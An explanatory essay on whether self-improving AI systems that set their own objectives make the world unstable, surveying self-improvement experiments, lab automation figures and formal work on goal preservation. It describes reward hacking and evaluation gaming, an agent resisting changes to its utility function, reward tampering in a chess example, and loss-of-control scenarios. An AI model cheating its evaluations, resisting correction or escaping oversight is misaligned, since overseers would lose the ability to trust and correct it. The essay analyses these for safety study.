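# Whether AI systems that set their own objectives and keep improving themselves make the world inherently unstable

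## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system builds a better version of itself, which then does the same. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and thought it would lead to an "intelligence explosion". For decades it interested mainly philosophers and a few computer scientists. By the end of 2026 heads of government were talking about it, although nobody had yet achieved it in fully autonomous form, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

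Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary in strictness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, means a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". That wording comes from Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, an October 2026 interview with Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science. Zittrain starts from the word "recursive". A recursive function takes its own output as its next input, as when one lists a person's ancestors by finding the parents, then the parents' parents, and so on. People mostly fear the loop for its speed, but Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, noted that crossing the threshold into self-improvement is not dangerous by itself. The scenario researchers have long feared also involves rogue AI agents and a lack of human control.

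Another worry concerns direction. If a system keeps rewriting itself, and has a say in what it is for, why should it stay what it was? From there some people go on to the thought that such systems make the world inherently unstable. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. The system sets its own objectives.
2. It keeps improving itself on new data.
3. Its objectives or its behaviour therefore drift without limit.
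4. No correction from outside can hold it.
5. So a world that contains such systems is unstable.

Executives, researchers and politicians have asserted parts of this argument, often several at once, but nobody seems to have put it in exactly these words. The five lines are a reconstruction of where those parts would lead if combined.

The "therefore" in step 3 needs its own argument, because a system could in principle revise its objectives and learn forever while staying close to where it began. The "so" in step 5 needs one too, because a drifting, uncorrectable program on a disconnected computer would not affect the wider world. One also has to assume that the system can affect the world through money, access to networks or people who depend on it. Zittrain says people are already building general-purpose AI into supply chains, the accounting of money, the routing of aircraft and the deployment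 of armed forces, and he thinks that trouble there could snowball. He also sets a "pretty high threshold of action" for calling anything catastrophic.

"Inherently" has to mean "under every design" here, because according to step 4 no correction could make the world stable. This is stronger than the sense used by aeronautical engineers, who may call a fighter aircraft inherently unstable because it would tumble without its flight computer, even though it flies well with one. The stronger sense makes the claim easy to refute, at least on paper, since one workable design that sets its own objectives, keeps improving and stays on course would be enough. A system that picked an objective on its first day and never learned anything afterwards would not count, because it would not keep improving.

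Even with such a counterexample, it could still be true that most designs drift, or that nobody today knows how to build one that doesn't. These weaker claims may well be the ones that matter for policy, but supporting them takes a different kind of evidence from a proof that no stable design exists.

### Four ways to set an objective

An objective is whatever a system's behaviour aims at. Engineers sometimes write it down as a function for the system to maximise, and sometimes leave it implicit in how they train the system. Theorists often represent an objective exactly with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A system pursues a final objective for its own sake and a subgoal as a means to something else. Much of the disagreement about AI that "sets its own goals" changes once one specifies whether the system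 is choosing its final objectives or only its subgoals.

On the mildest reading, a system that sets its own objectives chooses subgoals. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, gave an example in Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023). An AI told to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months might decide to invent a product, research what people like, negotiate with a manufacturer and sell the result online. The system would choose these steps to reach a goal set by a person. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and Turing Award winner, allows for this reading in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, where he defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, "possibly as subgoals of human-provided goals". Pursuing subgoals can cause enormous harm, as in his example of an AI that turns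 most of the planet into computing infrastructure to serve a goal that people gave it. But the AI's final goal doesn't change in that example, so it doesn't support the claim that such systems' goals drift.

A system may also choose which tasks to work on next within a broad field. In City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, describes something close to this, in which AI generates hypotheses, tests them in robotic laboratories and uses the results to improve further. Drift can start when a system chooses its tasks, because they determine which data it receives and therefore what it learns. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs.

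Further along, the system chooses the test for whether a change was an improvement. Zittrain asks how anyone would know what counts as "better" from one generation of AI to the next, and suggests that refining the definition may be one of the jobs people give each new AI. Descendants a few generations down might then differ a lot from their ancestors. He adds that the difficulty of defining "better" also shows how hard it is to get the process started. Suleyman described a related idea in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He spoke of agents that formulate their own goals, find "new reward signals" in their surroundings and use them to update their own weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Bengio offers a human parallel in the corporation that pursues profit within the law but also helps shape the law, by lobbying for rules that let it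 make more profit.

The claim has its full force only when the system chooses its final objective. Schmidt seemed to have this in mind in a CNN interview (2024), when Fareed Zakaria asked whether a self-improving AI could alter the objective that people had given it. Schmidt answered that humans control these systems in the short term, but that a system organised around curiosity and the search for power "could begin to set its own objective functions". He explained an objective function as what the system trains against, which is a measure of success. But his example, a system that decides that the most important thing is to learn everything, sounds more like a final objective. It is also not clear how new that objective would be in a system that somebody had already organised around curiosity.

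Two other complaints are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that an AI's objective may conflict with ours. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* quotes Andrew Leigh, who expects that a machine left to devise its own objective would be "unlikely to come up with one that accords with ours". That may be so, but an objective can conflict with ours and still be steady. The second complaint, from Yoshua Bengio, is about where an AI's goals come from. In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, an interview by Pomeroy and Whiting, he said that today's AIs have goals "that we did not put in". Those goals came from training, and neither the engineers nor the system chose them.

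### Improvement on new data

Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own code, weights, memory, instructions or objective. Continual learning is learning after release from data that arrive during use. A system can do either without the other, and neither amounts to recursive self-improvement. A spam filter that updates on each day's mail learns continually but never gets better at learning. Step 2 requires much more than that. It closely matches Suleyman's 2023 description of models that update their own code, retrain themselves and "produce fresh weights" from new interaction data, simulated or real.

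Sources disagree about whether an AI system would start improving itself unprompted. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because more intelligence makes almost any goal easier to achieve, and that people might not like the changes. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, first published in Lawfare, argues that the incentives are more complicated than the classic arguments assume. The premise that AI systems keep improving themselves probably doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because a company could build the self-improvement loop and switch it on.

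### Four meanings of "unstable"

A system is stable if it stays near some state, or returns to it, after a small disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable, unlike one balanced on top of an upturned bowl. When people call AI unstable, they may mean its objectives, its behaviour, their own ability to predict it, or the world around it.

Take objectives. Objective drift is a change in what a system pursues that nobody authorised, whether it comes suddenly or by degrees. An engineer's blog post, *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), treats this as the real danger of the loop. Its author calls speed "the boring risk" and worries instead about a process that slips off its objective one iteration at a time, with errors that compound. Some simple arithmetic shows what drift *without limit* would require. Suppose that every round of self-improvement adds one unit of fresh error, always in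 the same direction, and that correction leaves a fraction *r* of the old error in place. If *d* is the distance from the original objective, which starts at zero, then

*d* after the next round = *r* × *d* now + 1.

With *r* = 0.9, the distance rises towards 10 but never passes it. With *r* = 1, which means no correction, it reaches 100 after 100 rounds. With *r* = 1.1, where old errors cause new ones, it passes 1,000 before the fiftieth round. This is only an illustration, since real objectives aren't measured in units like these. Still, a system can keep making new mistakes forever and stay within a fixed distance of its objective, provided that something keeps correcting it.

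Comparison with an outside standard, such as a target, a test set or an earlier model, corrects a self-improving system when it drifts. It therefore matters a great deal whether the system chooses its own measure of success. If the measure changes along with the system, the system can keep scoring well while both drift away from where they started.

Behaviour can diverge even when the objective stays the same. An essay in Time describes capability growing in a positive feedback loop "with no known theoretical limits", as ever better AIs create ever better AIs. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture, doesn't require a change in objective either. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents Paul Christiano's view that current training methods produce models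 that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. An observer might conclude that such a model's objective had changed, when it may have been pursuing the score all along.

A system can be unpredictable without setting its own objectives. Few people can predict the next move of a strong chess program, for example, even though its objective is fixed. Zittrain describes "vertical" uncertainty, which arises when later systems differ from the ones that built them, and "horizontal" uncertainty, which arises when AI systems communicate with one another in ways that are hard to test by studying a single model before release. Both are real problems for safety engineers.

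In the remaining sense of instability, AI might push states and institutions towards conflict or breakdown. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, came closest to step 5 when he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that, as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves, "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that Burnham relied on research by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and later in under five months. These figures measure capability, so they cannot show whether a system's objectives drift.

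Others describe different sources of instability. A week before Burnham spoke, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a few companies and individuals, as Business Standard reported. Schmidt told CNN to expect a change in world order, then immediately discussed the race between the United States and China. IMD, a business school, uses "instability" to describe finance, and attributes one source of it to the near impossibility of specifying in advance every objective an AI must meet. A system whose objective never changed could cause any of these, so step 5 might be true for reasons unrelated to steps 1 to 4.

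### Correction from outside

A UN scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, which describes the panel's first report. These abilities are separate, so people may still be able to switch off a system that nobody can direct. Schmidt was referring to switching it off when he told ABC News that once a system can self-improve "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", as Fortune (2024) reported. Step 4 holds only if humans cannot reliably do any of the three.

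Suleyman's November 2025 essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, is the statement that people could most easily mistake for step 4. Suleyman (2025) writes that because a superintelligence could continuously improve itself, humanity will have to contain and align it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". By containing he means securing and controlling the system, and by aligning he means making it care enough about humans not to harm them. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. This is a heavy burden, but a task can be endless without being impossible, just as a thermostat keeps correcting the temperature for as long as it is left running. Suleyman says that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee safety, and he invites readers to tell him what he is missing. That supports the claim that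 no one knows a way to guarantee safety, but it does not show that there isn't one.

Zittrain thinks there might be ways to reverse course, but that people might not want to use them because cheap superintelligence would bring advances that are hard to give up. He also grants that a superintelligence could, by definition, outwit its makers, but he notes a sceptic's objection that when a problem holds by definition, the premises may assume the conclusion. This objection has some force against step 4. If "superintelligent" simply means "able to defeat any safeguard", then step 4 is true of superintelligent systems, but it doesn't show that a system that sets its own objectives and improves itself must become superintelligent.

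### Leaving out an ingredient

Suleyman groups the dangerous properties together. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that two design choices should give people pause: autonomy, which he said includes a system's ability to design its own goals, and recursive self-improvement. He saw no evidence at the time of a runaway process and put the concern about a decade away. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI chief warns future systems may need "military-grade intervention"* reports a later, fuller list that adds the ability to accrue resources, which supplies some of the reach that step 5 needs. He said that in five to ten years, stopping a system with all of these properties would take military-grade intervention. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he called a superintelligence that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts independently of humans the "anti-goal", because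 it would be "very hard to contain".

Suleyman's remedy is to leave out or restrict some of these capabilities. Inflection AI, the company he ran in 2023, did not work on autonomy or recursive self-improvement. At Microsoft he proposed systems with limited autonomy that keep to particular domains, such as medicine. To show that narrow systems can be useful, he cites Microsoft's diagnostic system, which correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult published cases, while human doctors managed about 20% at most. The company reported these results itself, and they don't show how well such a system stays contained over years of use.

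The safest AI that Bengio can imagine has no agency at all. His later project, Scientist AI, aims to build systems that have no hidden goals or preferences and whose only objective is to answer truthfully. He told Pomeroy and Whiting that it may be possible in the long run to build systems that act in the world but are internally inhibited from going against people's wishes. Business Standard reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, welcomes autonomy in driving and drug discovery but thinks it may need limits in systems that can help develop more capable versions of themselves.

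These proposals do not refute the claim, which is about systems that have all the ingredients. If anything, they suggest that the people proposing them take it fairly seriously. They offer a way to avoid its conclusion if everybody leaves the ingredient out, but Suleyman and Bengio both admit they cannot promise that everybody will. Suleyman concedes that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. Leaving out self-improvement is also technically difficult. Omohundro (2008) argued that building in an aversion to it would not reliably prevent it, because the system could get the same benefit by constructing improved copies of itself or external "assistants".

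An opposing view is that a capable agent would keep its objective rather than drift because, as Omohundro also argued, an agent that changed its objective would serve its present one badly. This tendency is called goal preservation. On this view, the danger is an objective that is stable and wrong. The essay in Time warns that once an AI has a goal and improves itself, nobody knows how to adjust the goal.

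## Does any AI system today set its own objectives and improve itself on new data?

No AI system today appears to do both in the full sense. At the end of 2026, some systems choose their own subgoals, and at least one chooses its own training tasks. Others grade their own work by a standard that people wrote. None of the systems described below has chosen its final objective. Self-improvement is further along, but mostly in experiments that ran for three to 200 rounds, on data that researchers supplied or the system generated itself. Companies also retrain products on data from live use, but the companies set the objectives.

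### Improving the system and improving the improver

The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) divides a round of self-improvement into four stages. The system diagnoses a weakness, proposes a change, evaluates it and, if it passes, implements it. A person may still have to approve the result.

They also distinguish changing a system from changing the procedure that updates it. A system's policy, *h*, is its current way of doing tasks, which includes its weights and any prompts, memory and tools. Its inductive bias, *B*, is the set of choices that govern how it learns a policy, such as which examples to train on. The update function, *U*, is the procedure for revising *B*. In round *t* + 1,

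*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

(*B*ₜ₊₁, *U*ₜ₊₁) = *U*ₜ(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁, *F*ₜ₊₁)

where *A* is the learning process, *E* is new experience and *F* is feedback on how well the system and its earlier changes have worked. *U* appears on both sides of the second line because the procedure can revise itself. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that do this and then use the revised procedure in later rounds.

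The paper's example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent could add a line to its own prompt telling it to run tests first, which changes *h*. It could revise the rule that selects its training examples so that more of them show this mistake being corrected, which changes *B*. It could also revise how it comes up with such rules, perhaps by searching over several candidates instead of making one adjustment based on failure counts, which changes *U*. In all three cases, the task objective, acceptance tests and budget stay as people set them.

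So a system can meet this definition without having any influence over its objective. The definition also allows a system to have such influence, because Pu and colleagues list the formulation of the objective function among the things that *B* may contain. Anthropic's definition concerns who does the work, and its phrase "fully autonomously" rules out a human who approves each change, while the survey's definition allows one.

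### Notes, prompts and tools

The shallowest changes don't alter the model's weights. For example, an agent might save a note for later tasks. Under the survey's definition, a note that lasts for only one task doesn't count as self-improvement, because nothing persists. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system the survey discusses, goes a little further by evolving its task prompts together with the "mutation prompts" it uses to rewrite them. The procedure for changing the mutation prompts stays fixed, so Promptbreeder revises *B* but not *U*.

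Live-SWE-Agent, one of the systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), modifies the software around its language model, especially its tools, while it works on a programming problem. It can decide much of how it works, but it is given the measure of success along with the problem.

### Choosing what to practise

An AI system can generate the data used to update its own weights. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model on programming exercises that it generated and tried to solve itself. They compare their method to AlphaZero, a program that improved by playing games against itself. Running the code in a Python interpreter shows whether an answer is right, just as the rules of chess determine who won a game.

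Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the program's output for that input. The model, acting as proposer, writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the true output. The model then acts as solver with one of the three parts hidden. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or work out the program. The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, before some penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers.

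The proposer's reward depends on how hard the solver finds the exercise. The solver tries several times, and if *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

1 − *s*, or 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.25 for an exercise that the solver gets right in six of eight attempts, and 0.875 for one that it gets right only once. The reward is zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for exercises that the solver almost never gets right.

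The "Absolute Zero" training method worked fairly well. Two 7-billion-parameter models gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on programming exercises they invented themselves. The name refers to the absence of human-made exercises in this training, but the models had already gone through ordinary pretraining.

This system clearly chooses its own tasks, and it creates the feedback loop described earlier, since the exercises it does now affect which ones it writes later. The researchers instruct the model to make new exercises different from past ones so that its practice doesn't narrow. They also keep both reward formulas and the three types of exercise fixed, so the model can't change what counts as a right answer or a good exercise.

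### Grading its own work

Python can check a program's output, but not the quality of a letter of advice. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, grade such writing itself. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers.

At the start of each later round, a separate, fixed model wrote a batch of new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and used the researchers' rubric to grade each answer out of five, three times. It averaged the grades and paired its best answer with its worst. Training on these pairs made answers like the better one more likely. The new model then answered and graded the next batch.

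Over three iterations, the first using only the seed examples, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, as judged by GPT-4. Its grading also came to agree more closely with held-out human rankings. It gained little in mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They expected the effect to level off. A follow-up paper, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and instead has the model grade individual steps of its reasoning.

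This model's measure of success comes only partly from the model itself. People wrote the rubric, but the model does the grading, and how it applies the rubric depends on weights that change with every round of training.

The training scheme that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses goes further by using no rubric. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose the model gives answer X twice the probability of answer Y. If training fits the rewards perfectly, with a scale factor of one, the odds go from 2:1 to 4:1 after one round, 16:1 after two and 256:1 after three. People still choose the formula, but which answers it favours depends entirely on the model's own probabilities, so the odds of X rise whether or not X is right.

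### Rewriting its own code

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system starts with one coding agent (a language model with tools for running commands and editing files) and keeps an archive of its descendants.

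In each round the system picks a parent agent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a feature it lacks and writes that feature into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive too, because a change that looks useless now may help a later descendant.

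After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a second benchmark. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and ways to review their own work. Versions of the system did worse if they always used the original agent to make the changes or kept no archive.

An agent that decides which feature to build next is choosing a subgoal, but the benchmark defines success. The researchers also set the rules for maintaining the archive and picking parents, and the language model's weights never change. Zhang and colleagues say such agents could in principle rewrite their training scripts and train a new model, but they left this for later because of the computing it would take.

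### Rewriting the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the coding benchmark probably also gets better at improving itself. This wouldn't hold for an agent that reviews papers. The system also uses a handwritten procedure, which it cannot edit, to tell each parent agent how to look for improvements.

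In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that part editable. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent gets little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

The researchers tested it on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing reward functions for a simulated robot. Over 100 rounds, the median test score rose from 0 to 0.710 on the paper task and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the robot task. The starting score of 0 on papers is misleading because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. Still, when they froze the original meta agent, the paper score stayed at 0 and the robot score reached only 0.213.

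Applying the improvement method to a new subject is a better test of whether the method itself has improved. The researchers took meta agents from these runs, froze them and had them improve agents that grade Olympiad mathematics. Within 50 rounds the median score rose from 0 to 0.630, whereas the original meta agent made no progress. Transferring the meta agent without the task agent gave almost the same gain, so the benefit came from the improvement procedure rather than from anything the task agent had learned.

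The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 rounds of self-modification, hyperagents with the transferred start reached 0.640 and those starting fresh reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains get harder at higher scores, and they do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

The hyperagents' inventions included a memory file. One entry recorded that the agent's latest paper reviewer was accepting 94% of papers and that accuracy had fallen to 52%, from 61% two generations earlier. The agent attributed this to an over-correction, wrote stricter rules for rejection and set itself a target of 62–64% accuracy. It chose the target but could not change how accuracy was scored. If it had been able to redefine accuracy, it might not have detected the decline.

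The researchers did not let the hyperagents change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds. They also fixed the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments, but let the agents edit it in preliminary runs. They set these limits for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep runs comparable, and they suggest making the evaluation process editable in future work. So the lack of a published system that rewrites its own evaluator is at least partly a choice, and it is weak evidence that nobody could build one.

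The abilities in these experiments are also spread across different systems. Absolute Zero changes its weights and picks its tasks but cannot edit its code, while a hyperagent can edit its code but its weights and tasks are fixed. Combining these abilities in one system would be expensive, but nothing in these experiments suggests it is impossible.

### Laboratories with people in the loop

An AI laboratory that uses its models to build the next ones is also a self-improving system, one that includes people. By the loosest definition, this kind of self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. The models now do more of the work.

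OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

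OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is weaker evidence that people set the direction than it sounds, because a short decision about what to work on can matter more than thousands of lines of code.

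Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, as of August. According to Fortune, "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Scribner adds that Claude collaborates on 90% of the work, by the company's count. Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself*, which shares its title with the engineer's blog post, describes how employees progress from carrying out a specified task, to designing an approach to a given goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. Work that Claude "leads" seems to belong at the middle level, where somebody else supplies the goal.

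The most recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October. In a study published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

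METR found that researchers at Anthropic use the models mainly as assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's conclusion, which was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it was confidential and could help other developers go faster.

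## Would a rational agent keep its objective if it could rewrite it?

None of the systems described so far could rewrite its own final objective, so most of the evidence about what a system with that ability would do is theoretical. The best-known argument is for goal preservation. If it is correct, step 3 of the claim is doubtful, because the agent itself would keep its objective stable.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that such systems will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. An agent can judge a new objective only by its present one, and by that standard the change nearly always looks like a loss. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that somebody wants to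 alter so that it also values checkers. The robot would resist because the change would lead it to play less chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent the goal from changing. He counts preserving the current goal among the subgoals that agents with very different final goals would share, an idea called instrumental convergence. In his example, an AI built to make paperclips keeps that goal through every round of self-improvement and eventually turns the universe into paperclips. By the same reasoning, an AI with a good objective would keep it too.

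A popular thought experiment, usually credited to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the point. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he foresees that he would then commit murders, and he doesn't want anyone murdered. It makes no difference to him that he would be happy with the result after taking the pill.

The argument applies only to final objectives, since an agent should drop a subgoal as soon as it stops being useful. Self-Aware Systems also notes exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept a new utility function that keeps some of its old goals if the alternative is destruction. In both cases, the agent accepts the change because doing so better serves its present objective.

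### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it fails for some kinds of agent. Their agents act in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, and its utility function gives the history so far a number between 0 and 1. Later numbers count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

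*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …

which can never exceed 1/(1 − γ).

Every action in the model has two parts. One affects the world, like a chess move, and the other decides what the agent will be at the next step. In one version, the agent chooses its next policy, the complete rule for what to do after any history of actions and observations. In the other, it chooses its next utility function, which determines its later behaviour. It can also choose to stay as it is. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time. They reason that if an agent with that much freedom makes only harmless changes, less capable agents should be safe as well.

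A rational agent's choice to keep or rewrite its objective depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate future outcomes, and on whether it predicts that a modified version of itself would act differently.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Foresees that its modified self will act differently? | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | not necessarily | seeks it |
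| Ignorant | its present utility function | no | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | yes | avoids harmful changes |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its utility function returns that reward, but a bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces the function with one that always returns 1.

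Some made-up numbers show how the three agents would respond. Suppose that each step is a whole game, that a win pays 1 and anything else pays 0, that the agent wins 60% of its games, and that γ is 0.9. If it carries on playing, it can expect

0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9² × 0.6 + … = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

The hedonistic agent evaluates the future with the utility function it will have after the rewrite, which returns 1 whatever happens on the board. It therefore values the rewrite at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and goes ahead. This is an instance of the paper's Theorem 14: for a hedonistic agent, no policy can beat always setting its utility to 1, because 1/(1 − γ) is the highest value any policy could have.

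The realistic agent still judges the rewrite by how many wins it would produce. It predicts that its successor would rate every move equally and so have no reason to play well. The rewrite would be worth 0 if the successor never won, and 1 if it won one game in ten by luck. Either way, the agent prefers the 6 wins it gets from playing chess.

Assuming the rewrite doesn't use up a move, the ignorant agent gives it a value of 6, the same as leaving itself alone, because it expects to go on playing as before. It has no motive either to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and might damage itself by accident.

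By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function in the situations the agent actually reaches. To prove this, suppose the present policy is optimal, and consider a successor that would do something worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so this flaw lowers the expected value of choosing that successor, and the original policy would have been better. An optimal agent therefore doesn't choose it. The successor it does choose is also optimal, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. For a realistic agent, changing the utility function is one way of changing the policy, so the theorem covers that too.

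The theorem still allows for self-modification. The agent could rewrite its code to run faster, for example, as long as it went on behaving equally well. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. The "only if" means that the other two kinds of agent have no such guarantee, though self-modification could still turn out to be harmless for them.

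I don't think the realistic agent quite qualifies as the stable design that would refute the claim, because it starts out optimal and has very little left to improve. It also knows exactly what each modification would do, whereas a real system might be unable to check a successor more capable than itself. The theorem shows that the power to rewrite one's objective needn't lead to drift, but it doesn't establish which kind of agent engineers will build. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can produce the hedonistic kind.

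In this model, ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. A program that adjusts its play after every game is still following a single policy, because the policy already specifies how to respond to everything the program might experience. The theorem is therefore compatible with an agent that learns from new data forever, provided the learning doesn't change its utility function.

The other limitation is that the theorem protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. The chess agent's utility is its reward, so it could reprogram the chessboard to report a win every time. That would be worth 10 under its present utility function. The agent would then have stopped playing chess without changing its objective, which is reward hacking rather than drift.

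### When the agent makes small mistakes

Real agents aren't perfect optimisers. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that how well the result of Everitt and colleagues applies to imperfect agents depends a lot on the type of imperfection.

The dangerous type is an agent that doesn't always pick the best action. Suppose that its first version falls short of the best achievable value by at most a small amount ε. By step *t*, the expected loss from following the policy it has by then adopted, rather than the original one, can be as large as

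ε/γ*ᵗ*⁻¹, up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ).

This bound grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of size *L* at step *t* only counts as γ*ᵗ*⁻¹ × *L* today, so an agent that tolerates a small loss today will also tolerate a much larger one far enough in the future. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound starts at 0.01, passes 1 at step 45 and reaches the ceiling of 10 at step 67, by which point the agent may have lost everything it could have achieved.

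To show that this can happen, Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies in which each replaces itself with the next. With the same numbers, the agent takes the right action for 66 steps and the wrong one forever after. Together, the wrong actions reduce the value calculated at the first step by less than 0.01, so the first version of the agent allows them.

An agent that cares more about the future deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the bound takes more than 900 steps to reach its ceiling. But the agent can still deteriorate, and designers may have good reasons to make it discount the future, for example if long-term planning takes too much computing.

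It is less harmful for an agent to optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor. The ability to modify itself then doesn't increase its worst possible loss, which doesn't grow with time. If its utility function is never off by more than 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. If its probabilities are never off by more than 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. These agents still choose what they judge best at every step, so they have no reason to adopt a successor they judge to be worse.

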